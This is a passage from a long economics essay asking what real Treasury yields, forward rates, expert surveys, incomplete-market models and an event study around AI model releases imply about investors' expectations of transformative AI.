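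A low correlation therefore weakens the argument only a little, but a low slope would weaken it more. At the slope of 0.09 that Borio and colleagues found for the years since 1980, a boom that investors were certain would happen would raise the real rate by only 2.5 percentage points. At the slope of −0.09 that they found for the whole period, it would lower the rate. Surprises in growth probably make both slope estimates too low.

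A more basic weakness of the reply is that nobody is certain of a boom. Investors assign it a probability, and a modest probability moves yields far less than certainty would.

### How a chance of a boom changes a bond's price

If growth is normally 1%, an investor who sees a 10% chance of 30% growth expects growth to be 2.9 percentage points higher on average once the boom is due. Multiplying this increase by θ would misstate the effect on the real rate by a wide margin, because it averages growth first, whereas bond prices average over scenarios, as in the formula that Andrews and Farboodi use.

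In this example, impatience is 1%, growth is 1% and θ is 1, so the real rate is 2%. With probability p, growth jumps to 30% in ten years and stays there. For simplicity, all rates compound continuously and each bond makes a single payment at maturity.

If a boom were impossible, a promise of one unit in 30 years would cost e^(−0.02 × 30), or about 0.549. If the boom happens, people in year 30 will consume 330 times as much as they would have without it. With θ at 1, the payment is then worth 330 times less to them, so in that scenario the bond is worth only 0.0017 today. With p at 10%,

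price = 0.9 × 0.549 + 0.1 × 0.0017 = 0.494

and the yield is −ln(0.494)/30, or 2.35%. A one-in-ten chance of the greatest boom in history has raised the 30-year yield by 0.35 points.

For other probabilities and other values of θ, the formula is

rise in 30-year yield = −ln(1 − p + p × e^(−20 × θ × 0.29)) / 30

where 20 is the number of boom years before the bond matures and 0.29 is the extra growth. When θ is 1, the term with the exponential almost vanishes, and the rise is very close to −ln(1 − p)/30. The table gives the rise in percentage points, starting from a real rate of 2% in both columns.

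| Chance of a boom | Rise in 30-year yield, θ = 1 | Rise in 30-year yield, θ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| 50% | 2.30 | 1.40 |
| 90% | 7.59 | 3.21 |
| 100% | 19.33 | 3.87 |

A modest chance of a boom raises yields only slightly because a boom can at most make a bond worthless. A 10% chance can therefore lower the price by no more than 10%, and a 10% discount spread over 30 years adds about a third of a percentage point to the annual yield.

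For the same reason, the size of the boom hardly matters. A one-in-ten chance of 10% growth would raise the yield by 0.29 points, and the same chance of infinite growth would raise it by 0.35. If growth of 30% lasted just five years before falling back to 1%, the rise would be 0.27. Cutting θ from 1 to 0.2 removes only about a third of the effect at this probability, whereas doubling the probability doubles the effect. θ matters much only when investors are nearly sure of the boom.

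Multiplying average growth by θ would give a 1.9-point rise in yields for a 10% chance of a boom, more than five times the correct figure. Although θ is 1, yields rise by only about 0.18 points for each point that the chance of a boom adds to average growth. Slopes estimated from past data mostly reflect small revisions to forecasts of ordinary growth, so they would overstate the effect on yields if investors began to see a small chance of an enormous boom.

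The original post by Chow and colleagues gives somewhat larger effects. It estimates that a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043 adds 1.1 points, compared with 0.74 in the table. The 1.1-point estimate matches a constant chance of about 1.1% a year that continues after 2043 and reaches a total of 28% over thirty years.

Their most striking figure, a rise of 13 percentage points for a 50% chance by 2027, depends even more on the chances assumed for later years. An annual chance high enough to reach 50% in five years leaves less than a 2% chance that transformative AI has not arrived after thirty. Most of the rise comes from this near-certainty about the later decades. Someone who thought transformative AI had a 50% chance of arriving by 2027, and would otherwise never arrive, would have wanted only about 2.3 extra points of yield on a 30-year bond. Few people hold that view, but it shows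 that a 30-year yield depends mostly on the chance that transformative AI still hasn't arrived when the bond matures.

### Why forward rates carry more signal

The 30-year yield in the example dilutes the effect of the boom because it includes ten years in which no boom can happen. The forward rate for years 10 to 20 excludes those years. With θ at 1, this rate is about 3.0% for a 10% chance of a boom, 4.1% for a 20% chance and 8.4% for a 50% chance. At a 10% chance, the forward rate rises almost three times as much as the 30-year yield.

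The forward rate for years 20 to 30, however, rises only from 2.1% to 2.5% as the chance of a boom goes from 10% to 50%, even though the boom, if it comes, is still going on. Both 20-year and 30-year bonds get almost all their value from the scenario without a boom, so the ratio of their prices, which determines the forward rate, is close to what it would be at an ordinary rate of 2%. The possible boom lowers bond prices mostly between the 10-year and 20-year maturities.

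If investors see a 10% chance of a boom, the forward rate for a very short loan jumps from 2% to 4.9% on the date the boom might start. The rate falls to 2.7% five years later and to 2.2% after ten. Forward rates therefore form a hump around the possible start date.

After the hump, the forward rate falls to nearly 2% by year 25, even though investors in the example expect the short-term rate that year to average 4.9%, given a 90% chance of 2% and a 10% chance of 31%. Investors accept a term premium of almost −3 percentage points because long bonds keep their value if there is no boom, when people are poorer and need the money more. An economist who treated the forward rate as investors' forecast of the short-term rate would wrongly conclude that they saw no chance of a boom.

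The actual curve on 2 December 2026 has almost no hump. The real yield was 2.91% for the first ten years, and the forward rates for the second and third decades were about 3.4% and 3.6%. The second-decade rate is only slightly more than 0.1 percentage points above the average of the other two. If that excess came from a possible boom starting around 2036, the implied probability of the boom would be between 1% and 2%.

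This estimate is fragile, because an error of 0.1 points in the 20-year yield would change it by about three percentage points. The official 20-year yield is also poorly suited to detecting humps in the yield curve. According to US Treasury's *Daily Treasury Rates* (2026), the government dropped the 20-year TIPS in 2009 in favour of a 30-year one, and it draws its real yield curve from the prices of the most recently auctioned bonds. None of those is close to 20 years from maturity, so a smooth curve between the 10- and 30-year bonds could miss a hump. The 30-year TIPS sold in the 2010s now have roughly 13 to 22 years left, so their prices would be a better test.

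The yield curve would also have no hump if investors were unsure when the boom would start. Suppose it has a 1% chance of starting each year, which adds up to 26% over thirty years. With θ at 1, the 10-, 20- and 30-year yields would rise by 0.67, 0.83 and 0.88 points. The curve would be higher and slightly steeper, as it was in December 2026, but a rising term premium would produce the same shape. The lack of a hump is therefore evidence against a widely held belief in a boom in the late 2030s, but it is only weak evidence against a belief that the boom could start at any time over several decades.

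### Implied probabilities in December 2026

Turning the formula round gives the probability implied by a yield:

p = (1 − e^(−30 × (y − b))) / (1 − e^(−20 × θ × 0.29))

Here y is the 30-year real yield and b is the baseline, the yield we would see if investors gave transformative AI no chance. Extinction makes a bond worthless, so p can stand for the combined chance of a boom or extinction.

Nobody can observe the baseline, so the table uses the yield of 3.28% on 2 December 2026 with six possible baselines. The first, second and fourth are past yields from FRED, and the others come from the Ramsey rule with impatience at 1% and θ at 1.

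| Baseline | Where it comes from | Implied chance, θ = 1 | Implied chance, θ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4% | Yield in December 2021 | 67% | 98% |
| 1.4% | Yield in January 2023 | 43% | 62% |
| 2.0% | Growth of 1% | 32% | 46% |
| 2.6% | Yield in December 2025 | 19% | 28% |
| 3.0% | Growth of 2% | 8% | 12% |
| 3.5% | Growth of 2.5% | None | None |

The implied chance of transformative AI is higher when θ is low, because a bond then keeps more of its value in a boom, so a boom must be more likely to explain the same yield. The choice of baseline matters far more, because changing it can move the chance implied by the same bond price anywhere from zero to near-certainty.

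December 2021 is a bad baseline because central banks were still holding rates down after the pandemic, so part of the rise in yields since then reflects the end of that policy rather than news about AI. January 2023 is better, but governments have borrowed a great deal since, which may also have raised yields. A baseline between 2% and 3.5% seems reasonable, and it implies a probability between zero and about a third if θ is 1. A probability near a third requires investors to expect long-run growth of only 1% without AI, which is pessimistic for the United States.

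Current explanations of the rise in yields also suggest a probability in the lower part of the range. Brooks (2026), in *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?*, argues that American saving and investment data overwhelmingly favour the budget deficit over AI as the cause. If so, most of the rise belongs in the baseline and the implied probability is close to zero. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, links the highest real borrowing costs in more than a decade to bond sales by both AI companies and governments. Even the part due to AI companies could reflect an ordinary investment boom.

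*AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (The News International, 2026) reports that strategists at the bank ING attribute about a fifth of the recent rise in long yields to AI, mostly through its effect on growth expectations. The 30-year real yield rose by 0.7 percentage points between December 2025 and December 2026. If AI caused a fifth of that rise, and all of that fifth came from fear or hope of transformative AI, the implied probability of transformative AI would have risen by about four percentage points. The true increase is probably smaller, since investors can expect somewhat faster growth without expecting 30% growth.

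Short-term changes in the implied probability of transformative AI are hard to take seriously. A rise of one basis point in the 30-year yield lowers the bond's price by about 0.3%, which adds almost 0.3 percentage points to the probability. The yield averaged 2.66% in April 2026, according to FRED, and then rose by 0.62 percentage points in under eight months. With the baseline held at its April level, the implied probability would have risen from zero to 17%, even if monetary policy or government borrowing caused the entire increase.

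Treating each bond as a single payment matters much less. If the example's bond paid interest every year, the rise in its yield would change by less than 0.1 percentage points, even with a 50% chance of a boom.

The chance of a slump can also offset the effect of a possible boom on yields. Suppose investors see a 10% chance of the boom and an 8% chance that consumption will shrink by 3% a year, starting in the same year. With θ at 1, the two almost exactly cancel and the 30-year yield stays at 2%. Two decades of decline would be extraordinary in a modern rich country, so this probably doesn't explain today's yields. But the baseline already reflects any fears of stagnation investors have, and nobody knows how large they are.

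### Which beliefs fit these yields

The yields of December 2026 are very hard to reconcile with a widespread, confident belief in an early boom. In the example, a 90% chance of a boom in ten years' time gives a 30-year yield of 9.6% and a forward rate of 21% for years 10 to 20. With θ at 1, the baseline would have to be −4.3% for that belief to fit the actual 30-year yield of 3.28%.

With θ at 0.2, a baseline real rate of about 0.1% would be enough, and the 30-year yield has been lower than that. But a boom starting in year ten would not affect the 10-year yield, so the baseline for the first decade would have to be the actual 2.91%. The baseline would then have to fall to about −1.7% in the second decade to match the forward rate. It is hard to see why investors would expect a drop of more than four percentage points in the baseline in the late 2030s.

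A boom that starts sooner would raise the 10-year yield too. If investors saw a 90% chance of a boom in three years, and θ were 0.5, close to the average slope in the 2023 draft, the 10-year yield would be 8.5 points above its baseline. To match current yields, the baseline would have to be −5.6%. Only a θ as low as 0.2 would raise the required baseline to around −0.7%, near the 10-year yields of 2021. Current yields are therefore consistent with market confidence in explosive growth in 2029 only if θ is unusually low and baseline interest rates are near their pandemic-era levels.

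December's 10-year yield is also consistent with lower probabilities. If θ is 1, a 10% chance of a boom in five years would add 0.8 percentage points to the yield, which would fit a baseline of 2.1%. YCharts' *10 Year Real Treasury Rate* (2026) gives the yield's long-term average as 0.99%. Using that as the baseline would imply a 23% chance of the same boom. This estimate is very generous because the average includes many years of exceptionally low rates after the financial crisis.

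Halperin described the limits of the method in similar terms on the Mercatus Center podcast in March 2026, when the 30-year real yield was 2.75%. He thought yields ruled out explosive growth on a short horizon, but growth of 5% would be hard to detect from them. He also suggested that markets did not expect a boom in the next ten or perhaps even twenty years. The arithmetic supports this only if he meant that markets are not confident of a boom. With a 2% baseline, a yield of 2.75% fits a 20% chance of a boom in ten years, and many people would call that chance of a second industrial revolution a short timeline.

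The probability that yields imply also depends on whether the standard model describes how people would prepare for transformative AI. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, puts published forecasts of AI timelines into a growth model. In the standard version, one-year real rates before the invention are about 3%, close to ordinary levels. Maresca then assumes that each household's share of the income from AI labor will depend on its wealth when AI arrives. Households compete for that income, which raises the one-year rate to between 10% and 16%. Both versions use the same timeline forecasts, so today's yields are consistent with those forecasts under the first version but imply that investors reject them under the second.

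### What economists and forecasters say they expect

Surveys can show whether yields are out of line with what informed people say they believe. The most useful is *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). Its 15 authors include Halperin and Trammell, who disagree about how much interest rates reveal. The final sample contained 69 economists, 52 people who work in the AI industry or on AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with excellent forecasting records, and 401 members of the public. They answered between October 2025 and February 2026.

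The respondents considered three scenarios for AI's capabilities in 2030. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant that can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, compresses years of research into months or days, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory. Many people would call that AGI. The scenarios describe what AI can do, and respondents could assume that businesses would adopt it slowly.

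On average, economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance, superforecasters gave it 12.6%, and the public gave it 18.1%. The table shows each group's median forecast of annual US GDP growth for 2045 to 2049, first taking everything into account and then assuming rapid AI progress.

| Group | Overall forecast | If AI progress is rapid | Median 10th to 90th percentile, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
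| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI industry and policy | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

For the years to 2030, all four overall forecasts are 2.4% or 2.5%. Government agencies and private forecasters typically expect slower growth, at 2.0% in the medium run and 1.7% in the long run. An investor who raised their growth forecast from 1.7% to 2.5% would want a real yield 0.8 percentage points higher if θ is 1, or about 0.4 points higher at the draft's average slope. So fairly ordinary optimism about AI could account for much of the rise in yields during 2026.

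The survey's median views are consistent with current yields. With impatience at 1% and θ at 1, the Ramsey rule gives a real rate of 3.5% for growth of 2.5%. The rate is somewhat lower after allowing for population growth, because the rule uses consumption per person. The 30-year yield in December was 3.28%. The economists' rapid scenario can replace the boom in the worked example, as a 14% chance that growth will be one point higher from year ten. That chance raises the 30-year yield by less than 0.1 points.

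More extreme views would not be visible in yields either. When Karger and colleagues pooled the AI experts' forecasts for the rapid scenario, the top tenth of the distribution reached their cap of 10% growth, and some individuals forecast much more. Three-quarters of these experts gave rapid progress a chance of 20% or less. Someone who gave it 20%, and thought it would have a one-in-ten chance of leading to explosive growth, would put the overall chance of a boom at 2%. In the example, that 2% chance adds 0.07 percentage points to the 30-year yield, about as much as the yield can move in a day.

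We cannot infer from these answers what bond investors think. Few respondents trade bonds for a living. The researchers contacted 4,866 people to get a final sample of 121 experts, and those with a particular interest in AI may have been more likely to reply. The survey also closed before most of 2026's advances in AI, so the same people might now give rapid progress a higher chance.

But a higher chance of rapid progress would not necessarily change the yields they would accept. The experts' disagreement about long-run growth came mostly from different views of how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less from different views of how soon it would arrive. An economist who became certain of the rapid scenario, and kept the median forecast of 3.5% growth, would want a real yield of about 4.5%, close to what American investors accepted in January 2000. The yield argument therefore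 supports a narrower conclusion than its popular versions suggest. Yields of around 3% are strong evidence that investors do not confidently expect 30% growth, but someone could buy a 30-year bond at that yield while expecting AI to outperform people at most work by 2030.

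## Models in which concentrated AI gains keep real rates low

The probabilities calculated from yields are based on the assumption that everyone's consumption grows at the average rate. But if a few people captured most of the gains from AI, most savers might expect to be no richer in 2040 than they are now, and they would be willing to hold bonds at a low yield. A bond's price depends on the people who most want to hold it, who may not be the people who get rich from AI.

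### Why unequal gains are not enough

Suppose the owners of AI companies consume 40 units this year and will receive 52 next year, while wage earners consume 60 and will receive 57. Total consumption grows by 9%. With impatience at 1% and θ at 1, owners would lend only at a real rate of 31% or more, but wage earners, who expect to consume less, would lend at −4%. If owners cannot borrow, wage earners hold the few bonds that exist, and the real rate is about −4%.

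If owners can borrow freely, wage earners lend them just under 4 units this year and get back a little over 4 next year. Both groups' consumption then grows by 9%, and the real rate is 10%, as the Ramsey rule gives for average growth. So unequal gains lower the rate only if something also limits lending between the two groups. If owners can borrow only half as much as they want, the rate is 2.5%, slightly lower than in an economy where everyone's consumption grows by 2%.

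Government debt can get around such a limit. If the government sold wage earners just under 4 units of bonds and taxed owners to repay them, the rate would again be 10%, even if owners could not borrow at all. Concentrated gains are therefore less able to keep rates low when governments borrow a lot.

Markets are incomplete when people cannot make all the trades needed to share their risks. Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, describes a sudden advance in AI that raises total consumption by 50% but halves the typical investor's share of it, so the investor consumes 25% less. The investor cannot buy enough AI capital to offset this loss, because founders and early backers hold much of it privately and some of it will belong to companies that do not exist yet.

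Chen's pricing rule for shares also applies to bonds. At Chen's θ of 4, and leaving out extinction, a 1% annual chance of this event lowers the safe rate by about 2.4 percentage points. If the investor instead kept the same share of consumption, and so consumed 50% more, the same chance would raise the rate by 0.9 points. AI agents wrote most of the paper, and Chen admits in the preface that one of its propositions is wrong, but the pricing rule used here is standard.

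### Wage earners who can buy only safe assets

Maresca's 2026 paper, whose abstract Marginal Revolution published, models an economy in which some people own risky capital. Others live on their wages and can't invest in it, according to Blockworks' *AI could send interest rates higher*. When AI automates most human labor, the wage earners expect to lose purchasing power. They can't protect themselves by buying shares in the companies that replace them, so they put more money into safe assets, and their extra saving drives the safe rate down to about zero.

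In the baseline calibration, growth rises from 2% to 11%. The equity premium, the extra return investors expect from shares over safe assets, rises from 6% to more than 20%. With impatience at 1% and θ at 1, the Ramsey rule would give a safe rate of about 12% for 11% growth.

The low safe rate and the high equity premium go together because someone has to borrow the wage earners' savings. Capital owners could borrow at zero interest, and if capital reliably returned 20%, they would borrow enormous amounts to buy more of it. They hold back only if capital is very risky or nobody will lend them more.

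The rule for uncertain growth, r = ρ + θg − ½θ²Var, gives a rough idea of how much risk this takes. Suppose owners can borrow freely and their consumption grows by 11% a year on average. With θ at 1, a safe rate of zero requires their consumption growth to have a standard deviation of 49%. If share prices rise and fall in step with owners' consumption, the equity premium is θ × Var, or 24%. With θ at 4, the standard deviation is 24% and the premium is 22.5%. These inputs are not Maresca's, but the results show that growth of 11% and a safe rate of zero are nearly enough by themselves to imply a premium above 20%. They also show how risky capital has to be if borrowing limits don't help hold down the safe rate.

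The near-zero rate applies to an economy in which growth has already risen, but bond yields fall only slightly at every maturity, even if businesses adopt AI very quickly. If this model is right, yields would barely respond to investors' views about AGI, so we could infer almost nothing about those views from an ordinary yield.

The most questionable assumption is that wage earners cannot buy risky capital. Many American employees own shares through retirement accounts, and buying an index fund is easy. But their holdings may be too small to make up for lost wages. Someone with a salary of $60,000 and $20,000 in shares would gain $40,000 if AI tripled the shares' value, which would replace only eight months' pay. Such a person has good reason to save more, but if they can choose freely, they may well buy more shares instead of bonds, which would push the safe rate up.

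### Owners who save more as they grow richer

In another model, from Caballero's (2026) *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, the extra saving comes from the capital owners who gain from AI. Caballero assumes that workers own nothing and spend all their wages, while capital owners value wealth for its own sake as well as for what it can buy. Capital owners therefore save a larger share of their income as they grow richer.

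When owners' consumption and wealth are constant, two conditions hold:

R = ρ − mc and c = RW

R is the real rate, c is owners' consumption, W is their wealth, and m measures how much they care about wealth itself. Because they enjoy holding wealth, they accept a return below their rate of impatience. And because their wealth is constant, they consume exactly what it earns. Together these give

R = ρ / (1 + mW)

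If impatience is 4% and mW is 1, the real rate is 2%. If AI then triples owners' wealth, the rate falls to 1%. If owners cared only about consumption, m would be zero and the rate would stay at 4% however rich they became.

AI makes owners richer by doing work that people used to do. If AI systems supplied as much labor as people do, workers' share of national income would halve, but their wages would not fall, because firms in the model also install more conventional equipment. Normally the return on capital drops as firms install more of it, since each machine has fewer workers to run it. AI capital supplies its own labor, so the return does not drop in this way until firms reach limits on data or power. The economy can therefore settle with either little AI and a high real rate or a lot of AI and a low one.

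To reach the low-rate state, investors first have to overestimate the return on AI capital for a while. This sets off an investment boom, and the real rate rises as owners cut their consumption to pay for it. If enough capital is in place when the optimism fades, the economy continues to the low-rate state. Otherwise it returns to where it started. In an earlier draft from May 2026, Caballero had rational investors reach the low-rate state just by sharing the same confidence, but the July revision rules this out. The May draft also shows that government deficits push up the real rate and, if they are large enough, eliminate the low-rate state.

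In Maresca's model, wage earners save because they are afraid, and capital keeps earning far more than bonds because it is risky. Workers in Caballero's model save nothing. Because that model has no risk, the return on capital falls with the safe rate in the long run.

Caballero's low rate also belongs to an economy that has stopped growing. While consumption is growing, its growth rate adds to the real rate one for one:

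R = ρ + growth of c − mc

In the example with a 2% rate, the desire for wealth lowers the rate by two points, while consumption growth of 30% would raise it by 30 points. If growth continued at that pace, the desire for wealth would bring the rate back to 2% only after owners' consumption had risen sixteenfold, which would take between ten and eleven years. The model therefore explains low rates after a boom much better than low rates during one. Caballero describes it as a possibility argument and does not calibrate it, so it provides no estimate of how far rates would fall.

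The evidence that rich people save more is good but disputed. Harvard Magazine's *The Saving Glut of the Rich* (2022) reports that Atif Mian, Ludwig Straub and Amir Sufi found that the 10% of Americans with the highest incomes save at a much higher rate than everyone else, and that they see this as a key cause of low interest rates. But *Saving Rate Heterogeneity across the Wealth Distribution in the United States* (Van Langenhove, 2026) finds that the usual method exaggerates the differences in saving rates between wealth groups because it ignores households' movement between groups. This does not directly refute the earlier finding, which is based on income groups, but it suggests that shifting wealth towards the rich might raise total saving by less than Caballero's mechanism needs.

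### A race to own capital

Maresca's model of February 2025 starts from a similar threat to wages and gets the opposite result. AI takes over all human labor, and productivity growth rises to 30%. Households compete for shares of the AI labor, and in the baseline a household with 10% more capital when AI arrives gets 10% more AI labor. Every household can buy capital, so they all save heavily to get ahead. But because they are identical and save the same amount, none of them gets ahead, which Maresca compares to a prisoner's dilemma.

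The table shows real rates, in percent, in the first year of the model under two forecasts of when AI will arrive. One is based on Ajeya Cotra's views and the other on the forecasting site Metaculus.

| Forecast | One-year rate | 30-year rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, no race | 3.05 | 7.21 |
| Cotra, with race | 9.85 | 12.22 |
| Metaculus, no race | 3.07 | 5.66 |
| Metaculus, with race | 16.34 | 12.47 |

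Without the race for AI labor, only the one-year rates look ordinary. The 30-year rates are still well above the actual real yield of 3.28%, so that yield does not fit either forecast in this model.

More saving goes with higher rates in the model because households save about 80% of output at first, which leaves consumption so low that they expect it to grow quickly. The Ramsey rule still holds. With the model's impatience of about 1% and θ of 1, a one-year rate of 16.34% corresponds to consumption growth of about 15%. No real economy saves 80% of its output, and Maresca concedes that the figure is extreme. Strengthening the advantage of wealth makes little difference, since doubling the parameter that controls it from 2 to 4 adds only 0.8 points to the one-year Metaculus rate.

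A less obvious assumption is that bonds do not count in the race for AI labor. Only capital earns a household a share of that labor, so anyone who buys a bond instead gives up some of that share. The interest rate must therefore be much higher than the return on capital, or households would borrow without limit to buy capital. If bonds counted equally, they would pay roughly what capital pays. That return falls as households accumulate capital, so the race would push real rates down.

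So whether the safe rate rises or falls depends on what people who fear for their wages can buy. In the 2025 model they can buy capital and want to borrow to buy more, so the safe rate rises. In the 2026 model they can buy only safe assets, so it falls. Maresca, quoted by Blockworks, says that the two papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities". Real employees are somewhere in between. A worried employee might move a pension from bonds into shares, as in the 2025 model, or build up a bank balance, as in the 2026 model.

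### When growth still raises rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish reply that growth still raises real rates in many models with incomplete markets. It does so when it lifts everyone's expected income in the same proportion and leaves their individual risks unchanged. In Iván Werning's model, income risk lowers the real rate by a fixed amount, so a jump in growth from 2% to 30% still raises the rate by 28 percentage points if θ is 1.

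The reply is weaker if bondholders get little of the growth. Suppose wage earners receive only a tenth of the extra growth, so their consumption grows by 4.8% a year instead of 2%. With θ at 1, they require a yield 2.8 points higher, rather than the 28 points they would require if they shared fully in the boom. Extra uncertainty could cancel that increase if it raised the standard deviation of their consumption growth to about 24%, compared with 75% under full sharing. A standard deviation of 24% a year is high, but not absurd for someone who might lose their career to AI.

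Very fast growth also makes it easier to compensate the losers. Chen argues that after an AI explosion even very wasteful transfers would work. In the earlier example, total consumption is 100 and wage earners consume 60. After ten years of 30% growth the total is about 1,380, so a 10% tax that wasted half its revenue would provide 69 units, more than wage earners consume now. After ten years of 11% growth, the same tax would provide only 14. People who trusted their government to redistribute would have little reason to hoard bonds before a 30% boom, but might have good reason to before an 11% one. Concentrated gains therefore explain low yields better if people expect moderately fast growth than if they expect the explosive growth in the original argument, unless they expect no redistribution.

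### Evidence that would separate the models

The models make quite different predictions about saving and returns.

| | Race for capital | Wage earners limited to safe assets | Owners who value wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who saves more | Everyone | Wage earners | Capital owners |
| Safe rate before or during the boom | Much higher | Slightly lower long yields | Higher |
| Safe rate afterwards | Very high | Near zero | Lower than at the start |
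| Return on capital compared with the safe rate | Lower until AI arrives | More than 20 points higher | The same in the long run |

Data on who holds Treasuries, and especially on who buys more of them as AI improves, would help decide between these models. Central banks, foreign governments, insurers and pension funds hold much of the debt, and none of them depends on a wage. Maresca's 2026 mechanism matters only if wage earners' savings reach the bond market through pensions, bank deposits and money market funds in large enough amounts to outweigh the other buyers. If AI news leads wage earners to move their pensions into shares, the race model is closer to the truth.

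It would also help to know what wage earners expect to happen to their own incomes. GDP forecasts, such as those Karger and colleagues collected from the public, don't show this, because someone can expect both 5% growth and a pay cut. A better survey would ask people what they expect to earn if AI can do their job, and whether they expect the government to replace any lost income. An experiment would be better still. Ciancio and colleagues gave Malawians more accurate information about their life expectancy and then observed how they invested. Researchers could similarly give employees forecasts of automation and record whether they bought shares, built up safe savings or did nothing.

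Expected returns on shares could also separate some of the models. According to Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming*, the 2026 paper by Chow and colleagues suggests that AI has a large effect on interest rates but an ambiguous one on the equity premium. If the safe rate fell while the premium rose sharply, that would favor Maresca's second model over theirs. But fear of an ordinary recession would also move the rate and the premium this way, so this test is useful only alongside evidence about wages and saving.

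Both low-rate models could explain why Andrews and Farboodi found that long yields fell around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Comparing different kinds of release might be more informative. In the May draft, Caballero notes that how rates respond can depend on who receives the profits from AI, and cites work by Daniel Björkegren that separates proprietary AI models from open-weight ones, which anyone can download. If yields fall because gains are concentrated, the release of a proprietary model should lower them more than the release of an equally capable open-weight one.

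## How bond yields moved when new AI models were released

Governments, central banks and pension funds all affect the level of yields, but they have little reason to change their borrowing, policy or investments on the day OpenAI launches a new model. Economists can therefore estimate how AI news affects yields by comparing how yields move around such dates with how they move at other times, in what is called an event study. Andrews and Farboodi carried out the most detailed event study on AI and found that long-term yields fell around major releases, mostly around those that seemed to bring AGI closer. If expecting AGI raises yields, as the yield argument assumes, yields should have risen.

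### Thirty release dates

Their July 2026 study covers the flagship models released by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, from ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 to GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025. They chose these four companies because their models most often ranked near the top of Arena, a website that asks people which of two AI answers they prefer. The study includes 31 models but only 30 release dates, because GPT-4 and the first Claude came out on the same day. Sixteen of the dates are in 2025.

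For each date, they measured how yields changed from 30 trading days before the release to 30 trading days after it, a span of about twelve weeks. They repeated this with 15 days on either side. These wide windows allow for early leaks and for investors who need time to work out what a new model can do. The yields are Federal Reserve estimates for ordinary Treasuries and TIPS that make a single payment at maturity.

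Over the longer window, ordinary Treasury yields fell by more than 10 basis points on average at some maturities. The fall began 10 to 15 trading days before a model's release, and yields were still lower six weeks later. TIPS yields fell too.

The windows often overlap. GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025, two trading days after Claude Opus 4.1 and 21 after Grok 4, so all three releases might have affected yields that day. Andrews and Farboodi separate the effects with a regression. They assume that every release has the same typical effect on a given day of its window, and that the effects of different releases add up.

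### Comparison with random and shifted dates

Yields can easily move by 10 basis points for reasons unrelated to AI. To see how often chance alone would produce such a pattern, the authors replaced the release dates with random trading days, keeping the same number in each year, and recalculated the effect 5,000 times. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the actual one if releases have no effect.

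A company may hurry out a model because a rival has just released one, and randomly chosen dates don't account for this. A second test therefore keeps the pattern of release dates and shifts the whole record of yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. Because this requires a lot of later data, the test excludes releases after 7 July 2025.

Both tests produce a p-value for each bond maturity, and with so many p-values, a few will be small by chance. The table shows p-values corrected for this. Economists usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

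| Releases | Comparison | 15-day windows | 30-day windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | Random dates | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| All 30 | Shifted yields | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 that brought AGI forecasts closer | Random dates | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| 17 that brought AGI forecasts closer | Shifted yields | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 that pushed AGI forecasts back | Random dates | 0.976 | 0.744 |
| 13 that pushed AGI forecasts back | Shifted yields | 1.000 | 1.000 |

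Only one of the four results for all 30 releases together is significant. The longer windows give weaker results partly because they include twice as much unrelated news, so the two sets of figures don't contradict each other. But the average fall of more than 10 basis points comes from the longer windows, where random dates would produce a result this extreme about one time in eight.

### Releases that brought AGI forecasts closer

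Some new models disappoint people, so an average over all releases may mix good news with bad. To separate them, Andrews and Farboodi used a Metaculus question that asks when a single AI system will pass a demanding Turing test, show general abilities in robotics and do well on a set of knowledge tests. They compared the median forecasts 15 trading days before and after each release. The forecast date moved earlier for 17 releases and later for 13.

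Yields fell around the 17 releases that brought the date closer, and the fall was statistically significant in three of the four tests. Yields did not move significantly around the other 13 releases.

A significant result in one group and an insignificant one in the other does not prove that the groups differ, especially when both are so small. A third test compares them more directly. It ranks the releases by how far the AGI forecast moved and by how far yields moved, then checks whether the two rankings agree. They do in the 15-day windows, where the correlation between the rankings is 0.61 for 10-year TIPS and the corrected p-value for all maturities together is 0.003. With yields measured over the 30-day windows, the correlation falls to 0.22 and the p-value rises to 0.441. The link between AI progress and falling yields is therefore strong over six weeks but hard to detect over twelve.

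If good news lowers yields, bad news should raise them, but the 13 disappointing releases did not. The paper suggests that these releases were still mildly good news. On another Metaculus question, about whether machines will match human intelligence before 2040, the forecast probability rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points around the 17 better releases and 0.5 around the other 13. This is weak support, because by the autumn of 2023 the forecast was above 95% and could hardly rise further. Almost all of the increase happened around the few releases in 2022 and 2023.

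### The ratio of Treasury prices to TIPS prices

Yields may have fallen because investors came to think doom (extinction) or bliss (limitless abundance) less likely, which would make every bond more valuable. To test whether this could fully explain the fall, Andrews and Farboodi compared the price of an ordinary Treasury with that of a TIPS maturing on the same day.

Suppose a 20-year Treasury would cost 44 cents for each dollar it promises, and a 20-year TIPS would cost 60 cents, if neither doom nor bliss could happen. A 10% chance of doom or bliss within the twenty years lowers these prices to 39.6 and 54 cents. If the chance then falls to 9%, the prices rise to about 40 and 54.6 cents. Both rise by 1.1%, so their ratio does not change. A change in the chance of doom or bliss therefore cannot move the ratio by itself.

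Around the actual releases, the ratio rose for longer bonds. The rise was significant at the looser 10% level for maturities of nine years or more, with stronger evidence for the longest bonds. So a lower chance of doom or bliss cannot explain all the movements in yields. The ratio rose because yields on ordinary Treasuries fell more than yields on TIPS, which suggests that investors also expected less inflation in the long run.

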